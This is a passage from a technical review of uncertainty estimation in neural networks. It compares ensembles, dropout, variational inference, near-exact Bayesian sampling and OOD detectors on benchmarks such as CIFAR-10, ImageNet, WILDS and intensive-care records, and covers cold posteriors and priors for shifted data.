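The earlier image patch had scores of 4 for sky, 1 for vehicle and 0 for building, which gave a softmax confidence of 0.936. With T set to 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.74. If 74 per cent of such patches are sky on clear days, the correction is exactly right. But if fog leaves the scores of many patches unchanged and only half of those patches are sky, their confidence is still 0.74. T corrects the overconfidence found on clear days and doesn't account for how fog affects the scores. On the advert data, temperature scaling even raised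 the median calibration error, from 0.097 to 0.113.

Bayesian methods can fail in the same way, because nothing in their training requires confidence to fall as fast as accuracy on unfamiliar data. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the CIFAR-10 corruption test with newer methods, including SWAG, which stores a network's weights at intervals during training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them. They also used a signed calibration error, which is accuracy minus average confidence, so it is negative when a classifier is overconfident and positive when it is underconfident. Their results therefore show how far accuracy and confidence each fell between clean images and the heaviest corruption.

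| Method | Accuracy (%), clean → corrupted | Average confidence (%), clean → corrupted | Calibration error, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5 → 68.9 | 97.0 → 90.6 | 0.045 → 0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7 → 62.9 | 92.0 → 77.0 | 0.008 → 0.141 |
| Variational inference | 89.8 → 58.4 | 94.4 → 85.2 | 0.046 → 0.268 |
| SWAG | 92.1 → 69.6 | 87.9 → 70.8 | 0.042 → 0.018 |
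| Deep ensemble | 94.4 → 73.3 | 94.1 → 80.8 | 0.010 → 0.075 |

In every row, confidence fell by less than accuracy. The ordinary network lost 24 points of accuracy but only 6 points of confidence. Dropout had the smallest calibration error on clean images and a large one on corrupted images. SWAG was underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowered its accuracy until it nearly matched its confidence. Anyone choosing among these five methods by calibration on clean images would have picked dropout over SWAG, which was the best calibrated under heavy corruption.

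SWAG's result is a success for a Bayesian method that uses a single training run, although the ensemble was more accurate. The result also shows that a low calibration error under shift can depend on how confident the model was on clean images. Ensembles of SWAG networks were so underconfident that their calibration error was 0.099 on clean images and still 0.082 under the heaviest corruption.

### Shifts from real applications

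Seligmann and colleagues ran their main comparison on six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications rather than artificial changes such as blur. In one task, networks identified animals in camera-trap photographs from new places. In others, they classified land use in satellite images from different years, or rated reviews by people whose writing was not in the training data.

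On the three image-classification tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks. In a fourth task, networks estimated household wealth in Africa from satellite images and gave a range for each estimate. The researchers compared the share of true values that fell inside these ranges with the stated share. On shifted images, the average gap was 38 percentage points for an ordinary network, 28 for a deep ensemble and 21 for a variational method with several components. All three were overconfident, so even the best would have given aid planners ranges that were much too narrow.

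Ensembles brought no benefit on the two text tasks, for which Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text. They suspected that the ensemble members started too close together and so settled on nearly the same solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image-classification ensembles also started from one pretrained network and still helped. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that architecture.

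Variational inference on the last layer gave the most accurate text classifiers, but they were no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuned ones, and on product reviews they were significantly more overconfident. The methods ranked differently on text than on images, for both accuracy and calibration.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

Early results were worse for inputs truly outside the training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Ensembles again did best, but even when their confidence was at least 0.9, their answers were right less than 65 per cent of the time.

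A hospital faces a similar problem when its patients change. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records from their first 48 hours. One dataset covered about 21,000 stays at a Boston hospital, and the other covered about 38,000 at hospitals across the United States. Most models ranked patients' risk well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but variational inference scored 0.63 and 0.61 on the two datasets.

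In the first test, the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test records, and repeated this for a hundred features. For most models, AUROC fell as the multiplier grew, until it was far below 0.5. The models were more certain about corrupted records than about genuine ones, even though values that extreme should be easy to notice. An extreme value can push a record far from the boundary between predicted death and predicted survival, where a classifier is most confident, and similar networks tend to be confident in the same places.

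Two of the methods that compare sets of weights did better: variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble, which keeps each member near its own random starting weights. Ulmer and colleagues attributed variational inference's success mainly to underfitting, meaning that the network had not learned the original task well. The anchored ensemble had more diverse members, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. Two simple models that estimated how typical a record was, without predicting deaths, also caught the corrupted values.

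The researchers next worked with medical professionals to choose groups of patients by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. They excluded these groups from training and tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher for them. In the Boston data, uncertainty distinguished newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, but none of the other groups.

Some of these failures would do little harm, because the models still predicted well for the unfamiliar patients. Most models trained without men, for example, ranked men's risk of death with an AUROC of about 0.85. The failure on emergency patients was more serious. Models trained only on planned admissions had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 on emergency patients, and their uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying those patients. Ulmer and colleagues warned that doctors might treat several such patients before anyone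 noticed that the predictions had become less reliable.

A last test used each dataset as unfamiliar input for models trained on the other. Variational inference and the anchored ensemble did well when trained on the Boston data and tested on the national data, but not the other way around. The two models of typical records did best in both directions. This suggests that the other methods lacked information about the records themselves, which training a network only to predict deaths does little to preserve.

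### Softmax confidence against better scores

The hospital study used small networks and tables of measurements, whereas most research on OOD detection uses photographs. By 2023, that research spanned hundreds of papers whose tests were incompatible. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common rules in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

Many of the methods add a new score to a single trained network. Some use the network's features, the values it computes just before it scores the classes. A nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. ASH removes most of the feature values before calculating the class scores. A simpler method uses the raw class score, without the softmax. The table compares the AUROC of these methods with that of softmax confidence.

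| Score from one network | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Highest raw class score | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH did much better than softmax confidence on far ImageNet inputs, but its AUROC was only 0.022 higher on near ones. No other score for an ordinarily trained ImageNet network did better than ASH on near inputs. On CIFAR-10, ASH did much worse than softmax confidence. The nearest-neighbour score did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but worse on near ImageNet inputs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently best.

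Another approach is to include examples of unfamiliar images in training and teach the network to be uncertain about them. This raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948 on unfamiliar images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, but the improvement was only 0.015 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The approach also assumes that engineers can collect examples that resemble what the system will later encounter, and a car may encounter something unlike any of them.

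The main comparison in *OpenOOD* included neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, so it can't rank them. It does show that softmax confidence is hard to beat on near inputs, and that a single network without any posterior can easily beat it on far inputs.

Zhang and colleagues then made the task more realistic by adding corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the inputs that should count as familiar. A detector now had to accept a blurred photo of a dog and still flag an unknown animal, and every existing approach had serious difficulty with this. A car's detector must do both, because an alarm that goes off in all fog is little help in spotting unknown objects in the road.

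### Ensembles and single networks in 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues published the missing comparison in November 2026. Their paper, *probly*, tested 23 methods with a common software package. For OOD detection, they ranked images by epistemic uncertainty. For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty, let the classifier reject a growing share, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over all levels of coverage. The ImageNet results below are averages over three runs, and a perfect score is 1 in every column.

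| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
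| Credal wrapper, same ten networks | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The deep ensemble scored only 0.008 better than the single network at selective prediction, and its higher accuracy may again explain part of that difference. Dropout and the Laplace approximation did worse than the single network. Ensemble methods took about 25 hours to train, compared with three for single models.

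On inputs far from the training data, the deep ensemble clearly beat the single network, 0.820 to 0.779. The Laplace approximation used only one network and did as well as the ensemble, a real success for a Bayesian method. Dropout and variational inference did no better than the single network.

Scores on near inputs are much closer together. An AUROC of 0.783 instead of 0.777 means the ensemble correctly orders six more out of 1,000 random pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. Temperature scaling, which adds one number to a single network, reached 0.788. The standard deep ensemble hardly passes the test set out at the start, which requires a higher AUROC than a simple rival on near inputs.

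The credal wrapper did better with the same ten networks. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, then measures uncertainty by how much the entropy could vary within those ranges. This raised the near AUROC to 0.800, and the best related method reached 0.806. Disagreement between networks therefore contains some information about near inputs that the usual entropy formula misses. The best method still ranked about one pair in five wrongly.

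The ten ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in fine-tuning, which may have limited their disagreement. On CIFAR-10, where the members trained from different random starts, the ensemble raised the near AUROC from the single network's 0.872 to 0.901 and the far AUROC from 0.912 to 0.928. The credal wrapper reached 0.918 near and 0.952 far. Dropout and variational inference did worse than the single network, with near AUROCs of 0.838 and 0.828.

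Single networks with feature-based scores were as inconsistent here as in *OpenOOD*. One method, DDU, estimates how common an image's features are in the training data. It scored 0.899 on near CIFAR-10 inputs, almost matching the ensemble, but only 0.681 on near ImageNet inputs.

Evidential methods were among the worst. They train one network to output both class probabilities and the amount of evidence for them, so a single run should be enough to measure epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, Posterior Network had the lowest far AUROC of all the methods, 0.564, which is only slightly better than guessing. Hofman and colleagues treat this as further support for critics who doubt that such networks represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

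### How the choice of test images changes the winner

The CIFAR-10 results show that testing on a single OOD dataset can mislead. On handwritten digits, dropout matched or slightly beat the deep ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.945 against 0.939. On CIFAR-100, which contains other objects photographed in a similar style, the ensemble scored 0.901 and dropout only 0.838. Digits, like the house numbers in the first ensemble tests, look too different from photographs of objects to be a hard test.

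The near ImageNet score can mislead because it averages two datasets with different results. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.717 on SSB-hard, which contains 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's own, and 0.849 on NINCO, which contains 5,879 images that its creators checked individually. The NINCO score is higher than the scores on the two far datasets, Textures (0.825) and iNaturalist (0.815). Zhang and colleagues had sorted the ImageNet datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, because resemblance was hard to define across a thousand classes. "Near" in these tables therefore means roughly "hard for earlier detectors", and other methods may do poorly on different images.

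Flaws in the datasets can also raise or lower scores. Zhang and colleagues dropped two popular datasets whose images had obvious artefacts, because a detector could succeed just by responding to those. They also removed 1,203 images from another dataset because they overlapped with CIFAR, which lowers the score of a detector that correctly treats familiar objects as familiar. In the first version of *OpenOOD*, some categories of outliers had appeared in both training and testing, so detectors could classify them as known objects instead of having to detect unknown ones. Many earlier studies had also tuned their detectors on the test images, which made results look better than they would be in use.

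The results also depend on the formula for uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure that counts disagreement only when networks predict different labels. On CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.799, and dropout's fell from 0.838 to 0.608. Both fell because the networks predict the same label for most inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and differ mostly in the probability they assign to it. This disagreement is weaker than in Gal's 2017 example, where the runs gave opposite answers with certainty.

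The separate hope that uncertainty would reveal inputs which an attacker had deliberately manipulated did not hold up.

### Choosing which examples to label

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, so it should show which new examples are most worth labelling. This is the idea behind active learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples, selects others for labelling, and trains again. Hofman and colleagues compared epistemic and total uncertainty as ways to select examples, measuring average accuracy over all rounds.

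The tests also included two simple baselines that need only one network and no posterior. One requested labels for examples chosen at random. The other used margin sampling, which picks the examples where the probabilities of the two most likely classes are closest.

| Method of choosing examples | CIFAR-10 | RandomRBF (synthetic table of data) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.794 | 0.875 |
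| Single network, margin sampling | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic uncertainty | 0.817 | 0.655 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, total uncertainty | 0.817 | 0.822 |

For most methods, choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty. On the synthetic data, choosing by epistemic uncertainty did much worse than choosing at random with a single network. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where a new label is especially useful. They leave open whether epistemic uncertainty is the wrong basis for choosing examples or the available estimates of it are too poor to test the idea.

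The ensemble led on CIFAR-10 mostly because it made better predictions. Even with randomly chosen examples, it matched a single network whose examples were chosen by margin sampling.

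## Were the approximations at fault, or Bayesian inference itself?

Dropout and variational inference often did no better than a single ordinary network in these tests, but both only approximate a posterior. Defenders of Bayesian deep learning can therefore argue that accurate inference would deliver the promised safety benefits. This argument is somewhat persuasive for dropout, because its claim to approximate a posterior was always weak. The hardest test of Bayesian inference in general came in 2021, when researchers used an enormous amount of computation to sample an image classifier's posterior almost exactly.

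### Does dropout approximate a posterior?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as evidence accumulates. Suppose someone estimates an average from N noisy measurements, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the estimate is 4/N, so its standard deviation is 0.2 after 100 measurements and 0.02 after 10,000.

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in 2016 that the spread of Monte Carlo dropout need not shrink in this way if the dropout rate stays fixed. For example, suppose a tiny network predicts the average of some measurements by adding up 100 weights, and dropout switches off each weight with a probability of one half. If the measurements average 10, training without a penalty on large weights settles on about 0.198 for each weight. Repeated runs then give predictions with a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 1. These figures are the same after 100 measurements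 as after 10,000, because they depend on the dropout rate and the number of weights, not on the number of measurements.

In deep networks, the spread of predictions under dropout can still fall as data are added, as it did in Kendall and Gal's experiments, because the new data change the weights. But the method doesn't tie how far it falls to the amount of evidence. Engineers can tune the dropout rate or learn it during training, and the uncertainty estimate then depends on how well that works.

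Ensembles have a related problem. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that ensembles trained on resampled data have no source of uncertainty besides the data. If all the examples agree, the members may agree too, even where they have seen very little data. To address this, they add a fixed random network to each member to act as a prior.

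The Bayesian interpretation of dropout also has a mathematical flaw. Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes*, show that its variational objective is ill-defined. Dropout's distribution q gives each weight one of two exact values, zero or the trained value. A posterior that starts from a bell-curve prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any exact value has zero probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite whatever the trained values are, and minimising it can't identify the best ones. For a variant that multiplies units by continuous noise, they found that the usual prior can leave the true posterior undefined, and called the problems "generally irredeemable". Dropout may still give useful warnings, but this has to be shown by experiment because the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

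Foong and colleagues showed in 2020 that dropout can also miss uncertainty between clusters of data. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the variance from dropout is a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between two clusters it can never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, however wide the gap. Simple variational inference has a similar limitation. Deeper networks can in principle represent the missing uncertainty, but Foong and colleagues found that variational inference often failed to capture it in practice.

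Near-exact inference does better on this kind of problem. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a small network trained on three separate clusters of points. The network's uncertainty was low near the clusters and high away from them. Here the approximation was at fault, because it lost uncertainty that the posterior contained.

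### Cold posteriors

A more troubling result came from Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They added a temperature, T, to Bayes' rule:

p_T(W | D) ∝ [p(D | W) × p(W)]^(1/T)

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling. At T = 1 the formula gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which favours the best-fitting weights more strongly. In the earlier example with two candidate networks, A had a posterior probability of 2/3 and B had 1/3. At T = 0.1, the two-to-one odds in favour of A become 2^10, or 1,024, to one, so B contributes almost nothing to the average. The effect is like counting every training example ten times. As T approaches zero, only the best set of weights is left, as in ordinary training.

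If the prior and likelihood are right, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. But Wenzel and colleagues found that at T = 1, a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a network that rated film reviews both did worse than a single ordinary network. Lowering the temperature T below 0.1 improved the image classifier's accuracy and calibration, and T = 0.0001 still beat T = 1. The best temperatures for film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

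Other researchers had cooled their posteriors for years, sometimes without drawing attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues list papers that used temperatures of 1/5 and below, in one case because of a programming mistake, and variational studies that weighted the KL term by as little as 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. Some of the field's good results therefore came from a procedure that Bayes' rule doesn't justify.

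They then checked whether their sampler was causing the effect. It computed gradients on small batches of data, which introduces errors, but on small networks with artificial data it closely matched an accurate sampler. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect either. They came to suspect the prior, a standard bell curve for every weight. When they drew networks at random from this prior, each network assigned most CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes, which nobody would expect of images in advance. Yet making the bell curve wider or narrower didn't remove the effect. They questioned the point of approximating the posterior more accurately if the posterior itself was poor.

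### Replies to the cold posterior

One reply is that the standard likelihood ignores how the labels were collected. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, observes that the creators of image benchmarks deliberately left out ambiguous pictures. Suppose an image enters the dataset only if three people independently call it a cat. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability of three such labels is 0.8³, or 0.512. The standard likelihood counts a single label and uses 0.8, so it understates the evidence. With S labellers, the correct likelihood raises the probability to the power S, which is roughly the effect of a temperature of 1/S.

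Aitchison tested the idea on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Cooling helped greatly when the model was trained on a single label per image, but hardly at all when it was trained on all the labels. As Aitchison acknowledges, this result is nearly built into the setup, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood about fiftyfold. In a more informative experiment, Aitchison added random errors to the labels, and the benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed. In photographs of galaxies, cooling reduced the error rate by a factor of about three where volunteers had agreed on the labels, but by only about 20 per cent in a random selection. Aitchison warned that a need for heavy cooling may still be a sign of bad inference or a bad prior.

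Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, similarly argue that common priors imply much more label noise than benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain. Cooling the posterior partly corrects this, because it reflects the belief that relabelling the same images would teach us little.

A second reply concerns data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reran the image experiment using Wenzel and colleagues' code, with and without augmentation. They also tried two ways of rescaling the values inside the network.

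| Rescaling method | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 (%) | Accuracy at T = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | yes | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Batch normalisation | no | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Filter response normalisation | yes | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Filter response normalisation | no | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior helped only when combined with data augmentation, and otherwise did harm. Cropped copies of training images supply extra evidence that the standard likelihood doesn't count, and a lower temperature may compensate for this. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2022 that augmentation makes a Bayesian classifier overestimate label noise, and that modelling label noise explicitly can replace cooling.

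Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because nobody used it there. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81 per cent originally reported. When they used a more accurate sampler, T = 1 gave the highest accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

These replies make a convincing case that cold posteriors don't refute Bayes' rule. But the most accurate classifier in the table used both augmentation and cooling, and an engineer who wants that accuracy must either model the labels better or tune T on held-out data. If the held-out data resemble the training data, the chosen temperature may work no better on foggy images than temperature scaling did.

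### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

In their main experiment, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampler that had served as the reference in the one-dimensional tests of ensembles. It treats a set of weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The sampler gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the path.

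Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, one sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's specialised processors. The researchers collected 720 samples, which took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary image classifier with 200 passes, so the same computation would have trained about 300,000 such networks.

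Nobody can prove that the sampler found every important region, but three separate runs gave consistent results for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities. Some individual weights did differ. The method is therefore much closer to exact inference than anything in the earlier benchmarks. The next table compares its accuracy with that of methods needing less computation, including SGLD, a sampler that uses small batches and skips the correction.

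| Method | Clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 |

On clean images, the results favour Bayesian inference. With T = 1 and a plain bell-curve prior, near-exact sampling was six percentage points more accurate than the single network and one point more accurate than the ensemble. It was also the most accurate method on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. The single network was the worst calibrated, and the other methods were comparable. For film reviews, the sampler's calibration error was between 0.024 and 0.029, depending on the prior. On CIFAR-10, the sampler was somewhat underconfident, and the ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated.

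However, the comparison favours the sampler, because none of the methods could use augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues' single ordinary network reached 92.2 per cent with augmentation, on a slightly larger training set.

The ranking changed on corrupted data. Near-exact inference lost 19 points of accuracy, while the single network and the ensemble each lost 12. A single ordinary network was more accurate than the average of 720 posterior samples when the corruption was heavy. The effect on calibration was mixed.

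Near-exact inference also did little for OOD detection. Its AUROC was 0.857 on near inputs (CIFAR-100 images) and 0.881 on far ones (house numbers), compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. A score based on the distance between a single network's features and those of the known classes reached 0.882 on near inputs and 0.991 on far ones. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ranked images by the confidence of the averaged prediction, so a better measure of disagreement might improve detection with the same samples.

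The samples also bear on whether ensembles are Bayesian. On clean images, the ensemble chose the same class as the sampler 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for variational inference. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles come closer to the Bayesian average than some officially Bayesian methods do. But on corrupted images, the ensemble's agreement with the sampler fell to 79.3 per cent, and the ensemble was more accurate than the sampler. Its good record under shift therefore can't come from matching the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods' gains on corrupted data "may be a sign of poor posterior approximation".

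### Why accurate inference can fail under shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights about which the training data contain no information. In MNIST, the pixels in the corners of every image are black and have the value zero. A weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction. If w is that weight and R stands for all the others, and the prior treats them as independent, then

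p(w, R | D) ∝ p(D | R) × p(R) × p(w)

The data D appear only in the part that involves R, so the posterior for w is the same as its prior, however many images the network trains on.

Now suppose that 100 such pixels have the value 0.5 in a test image, perhaps because of camera noise, and that the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel adds 0.5 times a random weight to the input of a first-layer unit. The variances add up to 100 × 0.5² × 1² = 25, so the unit receives random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Ordinary training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The 100 weights don't affect the fit to the training data, so the penalty shrinks them to zero and the pixels have no effect on the network's output.

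Averaging over many posterior samples doesn't cancel the noise the way it would in a linear model, where positive and negative contributions balance. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so the noise raises its average output, and later layers receive values unlike those they received in training.

On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network using near-exact inference was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinarily trained network, although the Bayesian network was five points more accurate on clean images. The next table shows results for a simpler network on handwritten digits.

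| Method | Clean digits (%) | Random noise (%) | Changed brightness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Variational inference | 97.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2 | 43.2 | 22.3 |

Pixels that are always black are the simplest case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of pixels is constant throughout the training data. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to small patches all over an image, are vulnerable if such a sum is the same for every patch. The experiments broadly match the theory's prediction that random noise should do the most harm, because it breaks these constant sums, and that moving or rotating a digit should do less.

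It also explains why cruder methods avoided the problem. A deep ensemble averages ordinarily trained networks, in which the unused weights have shrunk, and dropout starts from one such network. SWAG collects its weights late in training, when weight decay has already done most of this shrinking. The usual form of variational inference treats all weights as independent, so in general it can't reproduce the part of the posterior that causes the problem, though it can for pixels that are always black.

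A Bayesian might answer that the uncertainty is appropriate, because the training data don't show what a bright corner pixel means. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reply that a network shouldn't become this uncertain about an image that is still clearly recognisable. Their measurements only partly support them. On corrupted images, the Bayesian network was on average better calibrated than a single ordinary network, but under heavy corruption it was much worse calibrated than an ensemble.

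Small datasets cause a similar problem because they leave more weights undetermined. With 50 training digits, near-exact inference was 53.4 per cent accurate, compared with 66.4 per cent for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate. The 50-digit result is awkward for defenders of Bayesian averaging, which might seem most useful when data is scarce.

### Choosing a better prior

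In these experiments, Bayes' rule correctly combined the prior with the data, so much of the fault lies with the prior. Wilson had defended vague priors over weights by arguing that the prior over functions is what matters. A network's architecture restricts which functions are likely, even if the prior over its weights is vague. The near-exact samples seemed to support this. Three quite different priors gave accuracies of 86.6, 86.3 and 86.9 per cent on film reviews, and a wide range of prior variances worked well on images.

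But those tests used familiar data, where the training examples determine most of what affects the predictions. On unfamiliar inputs, weights that made no difference before can start to matter, and their values come from the prior. Wilson had noted that a flat prior has no effect on ordinary training but may have a major effect on averaging. The black pixels are an example of weights that start to matter in this way, and they show that good results on familiar data are no evidence that a prior is safe under shift.

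Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several standard alternatives to the bell curve, and none solved the problem. With one of them, accuracy on foggy digits fell to the level of guessing. They then designed a prior for the first layer's weights from the training images themselves, without using the labels:

first-layer weights ~ Normal(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ describes how the pixels vary together across the training images, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small constant. The prior is wide in directions where the images vary and very narrow where they don't. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black has a variance of only ε, so it stays near zero in every sample.

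This made the Bayesian network competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, though it still did worse than ordinary training when the contrast changed. The new prior also failed to help when the researchers added ten pixels to the training digits that revealed the correct label, then left them out in testing. A Bayesian convolutional network was about 64 per cent accurate with either the new prior or the standard one, while an ensemble reached 73 per cent and a single ordinary network 49 per cent. The misleading pixels vary a great deal in training, so the new prior allows large weights on them. A prior that protects against one kind of shift can fail to protect against another, and engineers rarely know in advance which kind to expect.

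*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines whether a prior favouring confident networks could make cooling unnecessary. Such a prior could repair the mismatch with clean labels, but a general preference for confidence doesn't obviously protect against weights that the data leave undetermined.

Wilson answers complaints about imperfect priors by asking what the alternative is, since ordinary training ignores epistemic uncertainty altogether. The experiments suggest that an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks is one alternative for corrupted images. It was more accurate than near-exact inference, took a tiny fraction of the computation, and depended less on the prior because weight decay had already removed the weights that caused the problem.

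## Can a classifier's uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs even in principle?

Better priors and approximations are both meant to make the posterior more accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect posterior would not make a classifier reliable at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wilson, one of the main defenders of Bayesian averaging, co-wrote the paper.

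### The argument against classifier uncertainty

A classifier is trained to separate a fixed set of classes, and its uncertainty is about which of those classes applies. Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has features that the network uses to recognise cats, such as pointed shapes, the network may confidently label it a cat. Its training did not require it to learn how both animals differ from aircraft.

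Li and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95 per cent accurate, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, because training had never required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't imply that an input is familiar. A Bayesian classifier can flag an aeroplane that one network confidently mislabels if other plausible networks disagree about it. But with unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the posterior contracts around a single solution, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero even for aeroplanes, which were never in the training data.

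To illustrate this, the researchers took features from a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty of that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior over the weights narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to that of a single set of weights. Engineers would want a detector to improve with more data.

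### Evidence from large classifiers

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, and networks were more uncertain about them than about other familiar images. When the researchers tested whether uncertainty could separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the usual thousand, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks also made the opposite mistake and were about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary ImageNet images.

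To measure the practical effect of such overlaps, engineers set a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A perfect detector would accept none, and guessing would accept 95 per cent. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, the average was over 60 per cent for each of four uncertainty scores, and 66.5 per cent for softmax confidence. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, did better but still accepted 45 to 56 per cent of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score.

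The researchers also estimated how well any detector could do with a given network's features. They trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. They call this gap irreducible error, which is too strong a term because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

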